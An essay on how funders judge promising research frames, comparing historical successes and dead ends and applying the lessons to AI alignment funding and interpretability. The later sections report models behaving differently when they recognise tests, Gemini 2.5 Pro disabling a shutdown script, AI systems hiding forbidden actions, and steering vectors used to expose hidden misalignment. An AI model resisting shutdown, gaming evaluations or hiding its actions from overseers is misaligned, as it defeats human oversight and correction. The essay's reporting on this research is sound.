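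The reply is sound as arithmetic, but it gives the funder credit for the whole value of a success, even if somebody else would have had the idea later. Suppose the idea is worth $1 billion a year and would have turned up five years later anyway. Then the funder gained $5 billion. If the gain comes 50 years after the grant, and the money could have grown at 3% a year elsewhere, it is worth about $1.1 billion at the time of the grant, which only just covers the cost. At a success rate of one in 400 the policy loses money, and if nobody else would have had the idea for twenty years it does very well. (A payoff that arrives after a deadline may be worth nothing at all.)

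Supporting the reply would require a record of frames that was compiled while they were new and includes the failures, along with an estimate of how much sooner each success arrived because of the people who worked on it. Nobody has assembled such a record. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who found that highly novel articles failed more often than other articles but still averaged 16% more citations. This mildly supports taking risks, but it is far from showing that a few successes account for most of the value, and citations measure attention from other researchers rather than benefits to anyone else.

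The reply also works better for large funders than for small ones. If one frame in 200 succeeds, a funder who backs 200 has a 63% chance of at least one success, while one who backs 20 has less than a 10% chance. The smaller funder will probably see 20 failures whether or not the policy is wise, so it won't be able to judge the policy by its results.

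## Which early signs separated the fruitful frames from the dead ends

Philosophers have proposed several early signs that a new frame is worth pursuing. We can roughly test these signs against the six successes, from Copernicus to Bell, and the four dead ends, as long as we use only what people knew at the time.

### What philosophers have proposed

Laudan held that it is always rational to work on whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest, even if an older one has solved more in total. One of his examples is Galileo's physics, which at first explained less than Aristotle's but was quickly solving problems that Aristotle's followers could not.

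The rate of progress is an unreliable sign because it depends on how many people are working on a theory. Physicists got a great deal out of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, until the late 1920s. Duerr and Fischer point out that the subject then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it revived with great success. A funder who demanded a high rate of progress would have dropped general relativity in 1940 and Carnot's theory in 1830, when hardly anyone was working on it. These cases don't strictly refute Laudan, who claimed only that a high rate is enough to justify pursuit. But judging by the rate of progress could also have misled a funder in the mid-1970s, when catastrophe theorists were rapidly producing models of riots and stock markets and counting each one as a success.

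*Indices of Theory Promise* (Whitt, 1992) suggested several signs of promise. In Whitt's view, an idea deserves work if it is empirically fertile and conceptually viable. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) explains that Whitt looked for analogies, which direct researchers to particular problems, and for experimental strategies, which help to solve them. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (Whitt, 1988) had already described three ways to strengthen a theory conceptually: refining its concepts, borrowing concepts from other fields, and bringing different kinds of fact under one explanation.

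Analogies and borrowed concepts are poor guides to whether a frame will prove fruitful. Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a waterfall helped lead to thermodynamics, but Kelvin's model of atoms as vortices, inspired by smoke rings, and Dawkins's memes, modeled on genes, led to dead ends. An experimental strategy is a better sign. Bell's theorem came with one, while memetics had almost none.

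Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed in 2014 that a young theory deserves work if it could become coherent later. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on choosing research programmes, lists their four criteria. The theory should have potential explanatory power, meaning it already explains something important that its rivals explain badly. It should have potential inferential density, or links among its own parts and with other theories. It should also be potentially consistent and have a "programmatic character", meaning a plan for solving the problems it can't yet solve.

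Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift met these criteria fairly well in the 1920s. Nobody knew what could move a continent, but Wegener could explain why fossils match on opposite sides of an ocean, and geologists could investigate possible mechanisms. Šešelja and Straßer also expect more of a theory as it gets older. Researchers working on it should be solving the problems it started with, or at least finding new ways to attack them.

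Judged by these signs in 1867, the vortex atom would have looked promising. Kelvin could explain why atoms are permanent, which his rivals assumed, and his theory connected atoms with fluid mechanics and the study of light. The requirement that a frame grow would have ruled it out, but not before the 1880s, when Reynolds raised his objection about the speed of sound and Kelvin gave up on proving that the rings were stable.

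Duerr and Fischer themselves propose comparing a theory's expected benefits with the demands of working on it. The benefits are the virtues the theory would probably have if the work went well, such as accuracy, explanatory power and consistency. The demands are mainly mental effort, which is lower when an idea is simple, resembles something researchers already know, or suggests its own next steps. An impartial expert has to judge the balance, and two experts may reasonably disagree.

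By this standard, the vortex atom was an excellent idea to pursue, because it might have explained all matter with one fluid whose equations physicists already had. Duerr and Fischer could accept that verdict, since they treat whether work is reasonable as a separate question from whether it leads to progress or a dead end, but a funder would want to know both.

They also discuss "no-lose" arguments, which try to show that a project will teach researchers something important whatever happens. Particle physicists argued this way for the Large Hadron Collider, because both finding the Higgs boson and ruling it out would have been very informative. If a project has a probability $p$ of the hoped-for result, which is worth $G_1$, while any other result is worth $G_2$ and the cost is $C$, its expected net gain is

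$$pG_1 + (1-p)G_2 - C.$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%, $G_1$ is 100 and $C$ is 10. If nobody learns anything from failure, the expected gain is 5 − 10, a loss of 5. If what people learn from failure is worth 40, the expected gain is 5 + 38 − 10, or 33. Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, makes the general point that the value of such an experiment depends much less on the chance of getting the hoped-for result.

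The experiments on Bell's theorem were bound to be informative if they gave a clear result. A result that broke Bell's limit would rule out the fixed values that Einstein wanted, and one that clearly respected it would contradict quantum mechanics. Work on a frame seldom comes with such a guarantee. Physicists failed to explain atoms as vortices, but their work produced tables of knots, which Duerr and Fischer would count as an indirect benefit, though nobody could have promised it in 1867.

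DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, treat research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and hold that a project is open to criticism when it breaks them. Their account fits memetics well, because memeticists asked how memes spread before they had agreed on what would count as a meme. Duerr and Fischer object that a list of duties and prohibitions doesn't help someone choose between two projects that each have some faults, which is the usual situation. The objection seems right, although a funder still has to find the faults before weighing them.

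Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures*, argues that any criterion for choosing which ideas to pursue should be judged against a range of possible futures for science. A funder who supports only continuations of successful programmes, for example, will have no alternatives if those programmes collapse.

Jamie Shaw takes a more radical objection from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Experts have to judge a new idea by what they currently accept, which the new research may overturn, so they can know only afterwards whether the idea was worth pursuing. For example, an expert in 1824 might have approved of Carnot's book because it relied on caloric, the accepted theory of heat. An expert in 1849 might have rejected the book for the same reason, though Clausius was about to discard that part of it.

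*What Should We Do in Science?* argues that a funder can often tell whether research will settle a question without knowing what the answer will be. For example, nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but people can estimate whether the planned experiments are good enough to find out. This argument works well for experiments but less well for new frames, whose best results often answer questions nobody had asked when the work began.

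### Six signs that a funder could check

Promise is easier to check when it rests on something that has already happened. Lichtenstein cites a distinction by the philosopher Ernan McMullin between the fertility a theory has proven and the fertility people still only hope for. And Nolan, in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, argues that whenever scientists value a theory's fertility, some more basic virtue explains why. The proposals above can be turned into six fairly concrete signs:

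1. The frame recovers known results. People can use it to get the main results of the old frame, or to account for the main known facts.
2. It fixes something that the old frame left free. Somebody can derive a quantity or an answer that previously could have been almost anything.
3. It yields solvable problems. Researchers are solving new problems with it, and a sceptic can check their answers.
4. It states a limit or an impossibility. Somebody has to have derived this. (Democritus said that nobody could cut an atom, but he only asserted it.)
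5. People other than its founders can use it. Two strangers who apply it to the same problem should get the same answer.
6. Something could show it wrong. People can name in advance a result that would count against it.

We consider each frame as a funder might have seen it about ten years after its publication. There was little organised work on memetics until the 1990s, and the atomists of the seventeenth century had no single founding book, so we are more generous with the dates for those two. We include catastrophe theory only as a theory of behaviour and society, where it failed.

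| Frame | Year of check | Recovers known results | Fixes something left free | Solvable problems | Limit or impossibility | Others can use it | Could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 1553 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Hamilton | 1845 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carnot | 1834 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Turing | 1946 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
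| Shannon | 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vortex atoms | 1877 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Catastrophe theory | 1982 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Memetics | 2005 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Early atomism | 1700 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Several of these entries are debatable. Reinhold had used Copernicus's models by 1553 but left out the moving Earth, which was the new part. Copernicans could also explain away the missing yearly shift of the stars. "Partly" seems fair in all three places.

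Hamilton has two awkward entries because he changed no predictions. His equations settled nothing about the planets that Newton's had left open, and any observation that counted against them would have counted equally against Newton's.

Carnot gets "Partly" for use by others only because of Clapeyron, whose paper appeared in the tenth year after Carnot's book. A funder in 1833 would have written "No". Turing's "Yes" in the same column rests largely on Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 compared what networks of nerve cells can compute with what Turing's machines can.

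No experiment can refute a theorem, but Turing and Shannon get "Yes" in the last column because they also made claims about the world. A procedure that a clerk could follow but no Turing machine could carry out would have refuted Turing's account of what "mechanical" means. If a telephone line had reliably beaten its calculated capacity, that would have shown that Shannon had described such lines wrongly.

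The "No" for vortex atoms in the second column is the most important doubtful entry. Maxwell would probably have disagreed with it, since he thought the theory had nothing to adjust, but by 1877 nobody had used those laws to calculate even one property of an element. The theory did rule something out, because a knotted vortex can never come undone, and catastrophe theory had Thom's proof that certain systems can jump in only seven basic ways. Both get "Partly" because the proofs were about ideal fluids and mathematical potentials, and nobody had shown that they applied to atoms or dogs.

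Early atomism is marked "No" under solvable problems, but Newton did prove that a gas of mutually repelling particles would obey Boyle's law. That was almost the only exception.

### What the dead ends had too

Recovering known results hardly separates the fruitful frames from the dead ends. Anyone free to choose the shape of an atom, or to decide what counts as a meme, can account for nearly any known fact. A funder might still require this sign as a minimum, but should give it little weight beyond that.

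The dead ends also had attractions that are not in the table. Kelvin and Maxwell were among the best physicists of their time, and both admired the vortex atom. Catastrophe theory rested on a deep theorem. Memetics, if it had worked, would have unified the study of culture under one simple principle. Someone who relied on expert enthusiasm, mathematical depth or unifying power would have backed at least one of the four dead ends.

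Adding up the signs doesn't reliably separate fruitful frames from dead ends either. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "Partly" as a half, Turing, Shannon and Bell score 6 and Carnot 5.5, while catastrophe theory scores 2 and memetics and early atomism score 1. But Kelvin's vortex atoms, a dead end, score 3.5, the same as Copernicus and slightly more than Hamilton's mechanics, which scores 3.

Requiring a frame to state a limit or be refutable would exclude too many fruitful ones, though both signs seem useful. Neither Copernicus nor Hamilton stated a limit. Carnot and Shannon did, but that is partly why they are examples here, so their entries in that column are hardly independent evidence. The case for refutability is stronger. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that in particle physics, where experiments currently leave many possibilities open, physicists have good reason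 to pursue even unattractive models if these are radically new or easy to test. Its four examples include the idea that gravity can repel. Ease of testing may well be enough to justify pursuing a model in such a field, but Hamilton's case shows that it is not necessary.

Catastrophe theory succeeded in optics but failed in the study of behaviour, using the same mathematics. A funder who had checked the work on light in 1982 would have found almost all the signs that were missing from Zeeman's models of behaviour, so whether a piece of mathematics is promising depends on what it is supposed to describe.

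Other differences between the groups were invisible at the time. In 1845 nobody could have known that physicists would need a theory in which $qp$ differs from $pq$, or that they would use Hamilton's mechanics to build it. In 1553 nothing suggested that the distances of the planets would lead to a law of gravity. It was equally hard to tell which obstacles would go away. The vortex theorists had equations they couldn't solve, and Gallager had codes that no computer of 1963 could run at a useful speed. Better electronics later made Gallager's codes practical, but no comparable advance saved the vortex atom.

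### How much ten cases can show

Of the six signs, fixing something the old frame left free best separates the successes from the failures. Five of the six successes had it, and none of the four failures did. If five of the ten frames were picked at random, the chance that all five would be successes is 6 in 252, or about 2.4%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were six signs to choose from. If the signs were independent and each had a 2.4% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least one did. The result also depends on how vortex atoms are rated. If Maxwell was right and they deserve a "Yes", the chance that luck alone would produce a separation at least as good as the revised one rises from 2.4% to 12%.

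The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. All ten are famous, so the selection effect applies to the failures as well as the successes. The signs might seem more reliable if the table included truly barren frames, which may show even fewer of them. They might seem less reliable if it included forgotten frames that fixed many quantities and still led nowhere. Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each story ended. A fairer test would give historians descriptions of unfamiliar frames, with the names and outcomes removed, and ask them to fill in the columns.

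A cautious reader could make a rough estimate by adding two hypothetical frames to each group, one with the sign and one without. The sign would then appear in 6 of 8 successes (75%) and 1 of 6 failures (17%), so finding it would multiply the odds of success by about 4.5. At the illustrative success rate of one in 200, a frame with the sign would have roughly a 1 in 45 chance of success. A funder would be right to prefer such a frame, though they should still expect it to fail.

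### Research affordances before practical ones

The six signs reduce to a simpler one, which is that researchers could do something with the fruitful frames almost at once, even when nobody else could use them. Copernicus's book contained a way to calculate the distances of the planets, and Carnot's contained new results about gases. Turing, Shannon and Bell each proved their main theorem in the founding paper. Within a few years, Jacobi used Hamilton's equations to find the shortest paths on an ellipsoid, which are also the paths of a bead sliding freely over its surface.

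None of the successful frames in the group spent decades offering only promise. Carnot's theory comes closest, but it lacked readers, and anyone who had read his book could have started work with it. This makes history a weaker defense for a frame from which, after twenty years, even its supporters have not yet derived anything.

The vortex atom also passes the test of early research affordances. Within ten years, Kelvin had his circulation theorem and Tait was classifying knots. From this progress, one could have correctly predicted that the work would be fruitful somewhere, but not that it would fail as a theory of atoms. Lichtenstein makes the related point that a research programme deserves less effort if the problems it promises to solve are uninteresting. The problems about vortices were interesting enough, but work on them did not help chemists understand elements such as sodium.

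A stricter test would therefore require that researchers can derive something about the subject the frame is supposed to describe. Vortex atoms would have failed it in 1877, as anyone could have found out by asking which property of which element the theory had been used to calculate. The stricter test separates all ten cases correctly, but the condition was added specifically to exclude vortex atoms, so it needs to be tried on other frames.

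One early sign of a fruitful theory was that it soon explained a puzzling observation. In November 1915, Einstein used general relativity to account for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, decades before anyone had a practical use for the new theory. Darwin's theory also explained a puzzle early, without any mathematics. Three years after *On the Origin of Species*, the naturalist Henry Walter Bates used natural selection to explain why some harmless butterflies look like foul-tasting ones.

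Supersymmetry is a harder case, because it passed the strict test and may still turn out to be a dead end. According to this theory, which physicists developed in the 1970s, every known kind of particle has a partner. It gave theorists thousands of solvable problems, and some of the answers were about the real world. For example, they calculated that three of the four basic forces should become equally strong at very high energies, which the forces narrowly fail to do without the partners. Fischer (2023), in *The Promise of Supersymmetry*, reports that physicists long considered the theory exceptionally promising, largely because it would explain some numbers that otherwise look suspiciously fine-tuned. But experiments have not found the partners, and Fischer doubts whether the theory will ever fulfil its promise.

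## The case for funding alignment theory only when it enables something

The affordance-first rule is to fund theory only if it already lets someone do something, or soon will. A funder can use it to avoid paying for decades of promising work that may come to nothing, as supersymmetry might. A large funder of AI alignment research once applied something like it, and two leading research teams have recently reorganised their work along similar lines.

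### The argument

The case for the rule has three premises:

1. Researchers who get no feedback from outside their own theory easily convince themselves that they are making progress.
2. The most reliable feedback is use. If a theory lets people predict or control an AI system that they couldn't predict or control before, something about it must be right.
3. Money and time are short. Whatever a funder spends on one theory can't go to other safety work, and a theory that arrives after somebody has built dangerous AI may be worth nothing.

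The failures of catastrophe theory and memetics support the first premise, since theorists in both fields tended to mistake new descriptions of familiar facts for progress. Alignment theorists run a greater risk of making this mistake because nobody can yet test a theory on the future AI systems it is meant for.

The second premise needs more care, because mathematicians get excellent feedback by checking each other's proofs, even when nobody uses the results. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Kelvin's circulation theorem was correct, but chemists learned nothing about sodium from it. When people use a theory successfully, they also have evidence that it applies to the thing they care about.

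The strength of the third premise depends on when AI becomes dangerous. A delay like the 27 years between Bell's theorem and Ekert's cryptography would be far too long for someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years, but not for someone who expects it in 2100.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2000 to prepare for machines that exceed human intelligence. From 2013 it worked mainly on agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had begun funding work on the risks of advanced AI, considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years. The foundation's staff found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, partly because much of it didn't belong to any established academic field, so they organised an extensive review.

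MIRI sent five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, before calculating a very distant digit of π, you might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. The fifth result was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

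Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four results that existed as papers. The outside reviewers came from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

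The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although the paper on self-reasoning impressed its outside reviewer. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Half of that period has passed, and the most capable AI systems are deep-learning models, so that outcome now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

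MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. That is a fair criticism of the review method. But a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction, so it gave the foundation no reason to think better of the work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. A strict affordance-first funder would have given nothing, and most of the reasons for giving anything had little to do with what the theory enabled:

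- The staff distrusted their own assessment. Christiano had thought about the subject longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic.
- MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else had.
- The grant might bring more technical people, and more varied ideas, into a small field.
- MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the foundation thought they should be paid something for it.

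The foundation applied the same rule to future funding. It expected to stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### Dewey's doubts and a larger grant

In 2017 Dewey explained his doubts about MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design", which aimed for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. MIRI thought designers would need this description to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Dewey agreed that nobody had such a description and that some mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that the description would fit the systems people actually build.

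His main reason was that he had found no case in which a description of this kind had helped anyone design, explain or repair an AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much smaller benefit than the one MIRI promised. If such theories were going to apply to advanced AI, he expected at least a few to apply to current AI.

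Dewey also noted that few AI researchers strongly supported the work. He thought that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of would probably leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. Allowing for other research lowered his estimate to about 10%.

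An estimate of 10% is generous by the standards of most unused frames, but it assumes that the theory matures. If the theory had a one in ten chance of maturing in time, the overall chance would be 1%. Even 1% might justify a few million dollars if a catastrophe is at stake, so Dewey's case against the work depends heavily on his view that other research was a better use of the money.

The shortage of supporters is Dewey's weakest reason. Carnot had almost none for ten years, and Dewey thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. The lack of precedents is a better reason, partly because someone could produce one. Dewey thought that trying to apply such descriptions to real systems would be very informative and was the most likely way for him to become more optimistic.

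Later that year Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than planned, giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Logical induction, which MIRI had by then published, is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Someone who bets against these probabilities using a reasonably fast strategy can't make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

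The foundation had also made other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. Its advisors were still sceptical on balance, but its staff now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable because it was so unlike other work on AI safety.

Logical induction enabled further research but had no practical use, so under a strict version of the rule, the larger grant would have been a mistake. The foundation had better reason to value an unusual approach than to rely on one expert's enthusiasm. Maxwell was also enthusiastic about Kelvin's vortex atoms, which proved wrong as a theory of matter.

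### What DeepMind's team learned from sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 the team announced a more modest approach, "pragmatic" interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) defend this approach partly by describing their own mistakes.

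The main one concerned sparse autoencoders. At each stage of processing a piece of text, a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which we can call $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Ideally each direction stands for one concept, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that concept is present. ($b$ is a constant.) A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

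$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises using many concepts at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that gave a smaller error for the same number of concepts. But nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered, or how small it had to be before the dictionary of concepts described the model well. The researchers learned much more when they tried to use the autoencoders for something. Their prediction that a classifier built from the dictionary's concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly false. The autoencoders also did badly at making models forget selected knowledge. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows any facts about the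 person or place in a question. The team decided that these results did not justify the field's level of investment and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues now recommend using proxy tasks to track progress. Researchers can measure these tasks on today's models to check whether they are getting closer to a goal they can't measure directly. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when someone is testing them, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. To check any proxy task, they suggest asking whether success at it would convince you that you were closer to the goal.

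Nanda and colleagues still allow work driven by curiosity, within limits. They say researchers should start somewhere that useful discoveries seem likely, such as a real model's deceptive behaviour, and explore for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, researchers should look for a task on which their new insight makes a difference. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once before moving on. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

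### From 0% to 8%

Their leading example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release. The measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a way around this. In outline, they took two contrasting prompts, one of which suggests a test, and subtracted the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. The result, called a steering vector, is a list of numbers that roughly represents "this is a test". When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

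This had practical value because it let auditors see a problem that their tests had hidden. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model when they achieved it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector made from one pair of prompts, despite the effort that had gone into them.

Nanda and colleagues caution that the vector behind the 8% result might have contained ideas related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, so that changing it caused bad actions the model would otherwise never have taken. They don't believe this happened, but they think it is important to check. They also call today's alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users.

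The example supports only part of their advice. An affordance was a good test of the idea, but nobody found the idea by looking for one. The project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and that focusing on them too much is risky.

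### Anthropic's change of course

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

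One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while less complete methods have begun to work. Another is that people are losing an easier way to monitor AI, which is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Overseers may therefore need to inspect a model's activations directly.

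The third reason is that AI systems have already done harm. They have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People who investigate such incidents often want to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability researchers are trained to answer that kind of question.

The natural language autoencoder is one of the methods that have begun to work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a low reconstruction error would not have been enough to show that the method worked. The researchers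 also used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and confirmed these findings by other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. Lindsey says that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

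These two changes of direction are not independent evidence for the rule. Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind team's argument, and both teams work inside companies with urgent problems and privileged access to the newest models. Neither team had been doing theory like MIRI's, but the lesson about feedback probably still applies to it. The autoencoder researchers had real models to experiment on and still spent months improving a metric without learning much, and a theorist with no such system could easily lose more time.

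### When the measure improves and understanding does not

Researchers could get better at the proxy task without getting any closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. A similar problem occurred in the work on Sonnet 4.5, where several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not change how it behaved.

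Most coding theorists similarly spent about twenty years on the wrong target. Unlike alignment researchers, however, they had a formula, Shannon's, that they could use to check how far their codes still had to go.

The DeepMind team's answer is to keep attacking its own proxy tasks and to replace any that stop tracking the goal. It also argues that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who had not been told what it was, tried to discover it. (This was an imperfect test, because the investigators had some of the suspicious training documents and could partly solve the problem by searching them.)

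A prediction can serve the same purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, telling it plainly that shutdown did should solve the problem. With that instruction, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even when told this, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

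These answers reduce the danger but don't remove it. Someone has to judge whether a task still measures progress toward the goal, and that person can be fooled too. But a funder who gives up proxy tasks has to rely on the researchers' own sense of their progress, which is worse.

### What the rule would have rejected

If a funder had judged each of the six successful frames ten years after publication by whether it had enabled something practical, Hamilton, Turing and Bell would have failed. Carnot would probably have failed too, for lack of readers. Copernicus would have passed only because of his tables, which did not need a moving Earth, and only Shannon would have passed comfortably. The rule would have rejected all four dead ends, but also four of the six successes.

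Supporters can reply that a funder with a deadline is trying to get results in time, not to help science in general. Hamilton's equations became essential to quantum mechanics after ninety years, which is too late for someone who needs results in ten. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that would be useful within two to five. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how confident the funder is in the deadline.

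A more awkward objection is that the rule can stop promising work just before it succeeds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they wrongly concluded that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts and that a network must be untangled before anyone can study it directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, spent many months examining neurons and now thinks most of the evidence for such mixing came from ordinary flaws in an early image model. In a comparable network with a better architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If that holds for language models too, the ambitious programme may have much better prospects than the DeepMind team thought when it changed course.

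Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a neuron that is easy to label does not yet give anyone control over a model. But a strict two-week limit might well have ended the project before it found anything. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want some of the field to continue with it. They argue that too many researchers already prefer it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. This is a much weaker claim than saying that funders should pay only for practical work. Richard Ngo's reply is mainly an objection to the stronger claim, since he argues that Newton and Darwin could not have forecast the uses of their theories.

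### Which affordances should count

Funding only theory that enables something practical makes sense only for a funder who is confident that time is very short. For anyone else, the rule excludes too much, because it would have rejected Turing's paper along with memetics.

A rule that also accepts research affordances can make that distinction and still give researchers feedback. But it is easier to satisfy without achieving anything, since a capable theorist can nearly always prove something. It helps to require that the result concern the kind of system the theory is supposed to describe, and that people outside the group be able to check it. The DeepMind team's standard is already close to this. The team accepts a successful prediction as evidence of understanding even if the prediction has no obvious connection with safety, but wants researchers to state it in terms of what the model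 does, without the vocabulary of their own method.

Logical induction clearly met the second condition in 2017, because any competent mathematician could check the proof, but it was doubtful whether it met the first. The proof is about an idealised reasoner that may need far more computing time than any real machine has, and Dewey complained that he knew of no one who had used work of this kind to explain or improve an actual AI system. Tait's work on knots was in much the same position in 1877, sound as mathematics but unconnected with any real chemical element. Under this version of the rule, a funder could reasonably have paid MIRI to look for a connection between logical induction and actual AI systems, and should have agreed beforehand on what would count as finding one.

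## The case for funding alignment understanding before it enables anything

The understanding-first rule is to fund theory according to how much confusion it removes, even if nobody can see a use for it yet. By this rule, MIRI's logical induction was a success as soon as it appeared, because it gave researchers a clear account of something that had baffled them. The case for the rule rests on three claims about AI and on having some way to tell that confusion has gone down, a requirement its supporters discuss less.

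### The argument

Supporters mainly argue that people's concepts are still too muddled to state the alignment problem. Nate Soares (2018), who then ran MIRI, gave an example in a research update. A Go program seems safe partly because it reasons only about the board and not about the real world. But Soares could not say what "reasoning about the real world" means. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it, although they knew no physics and thought the forest was full of spirits. Without a definition, nobody can check whether a new AI system does it too.

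Muddle also makes it hard to divide up work. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* uses the example of telephone engineers before Shannon. One team wants a cable that carries as much signal as possible, while the team designing the encoder wants a cable that stops calls from interfering with each other. They talk past each other because neither knows whether a clever code could deal with interference on any cable. Shannon's theorems settled that question, so each team could work on its own half of the problem long before anyone had a code close to the limit the theorems set. Alignment researchers have no such agreement and spend much of their time defending their choice of question.

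History only partly supports this claim. Until Turing and Church defined "mechanical", nobody could have proved that the decision problem has no mechanical solution. But engineers built good steam engines without Carnot's theory and computers without Turing's. Soares agrees that people could build very powerful AI without understanding it, and this worries him. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Developers who rely on trial and error might likewise end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for.

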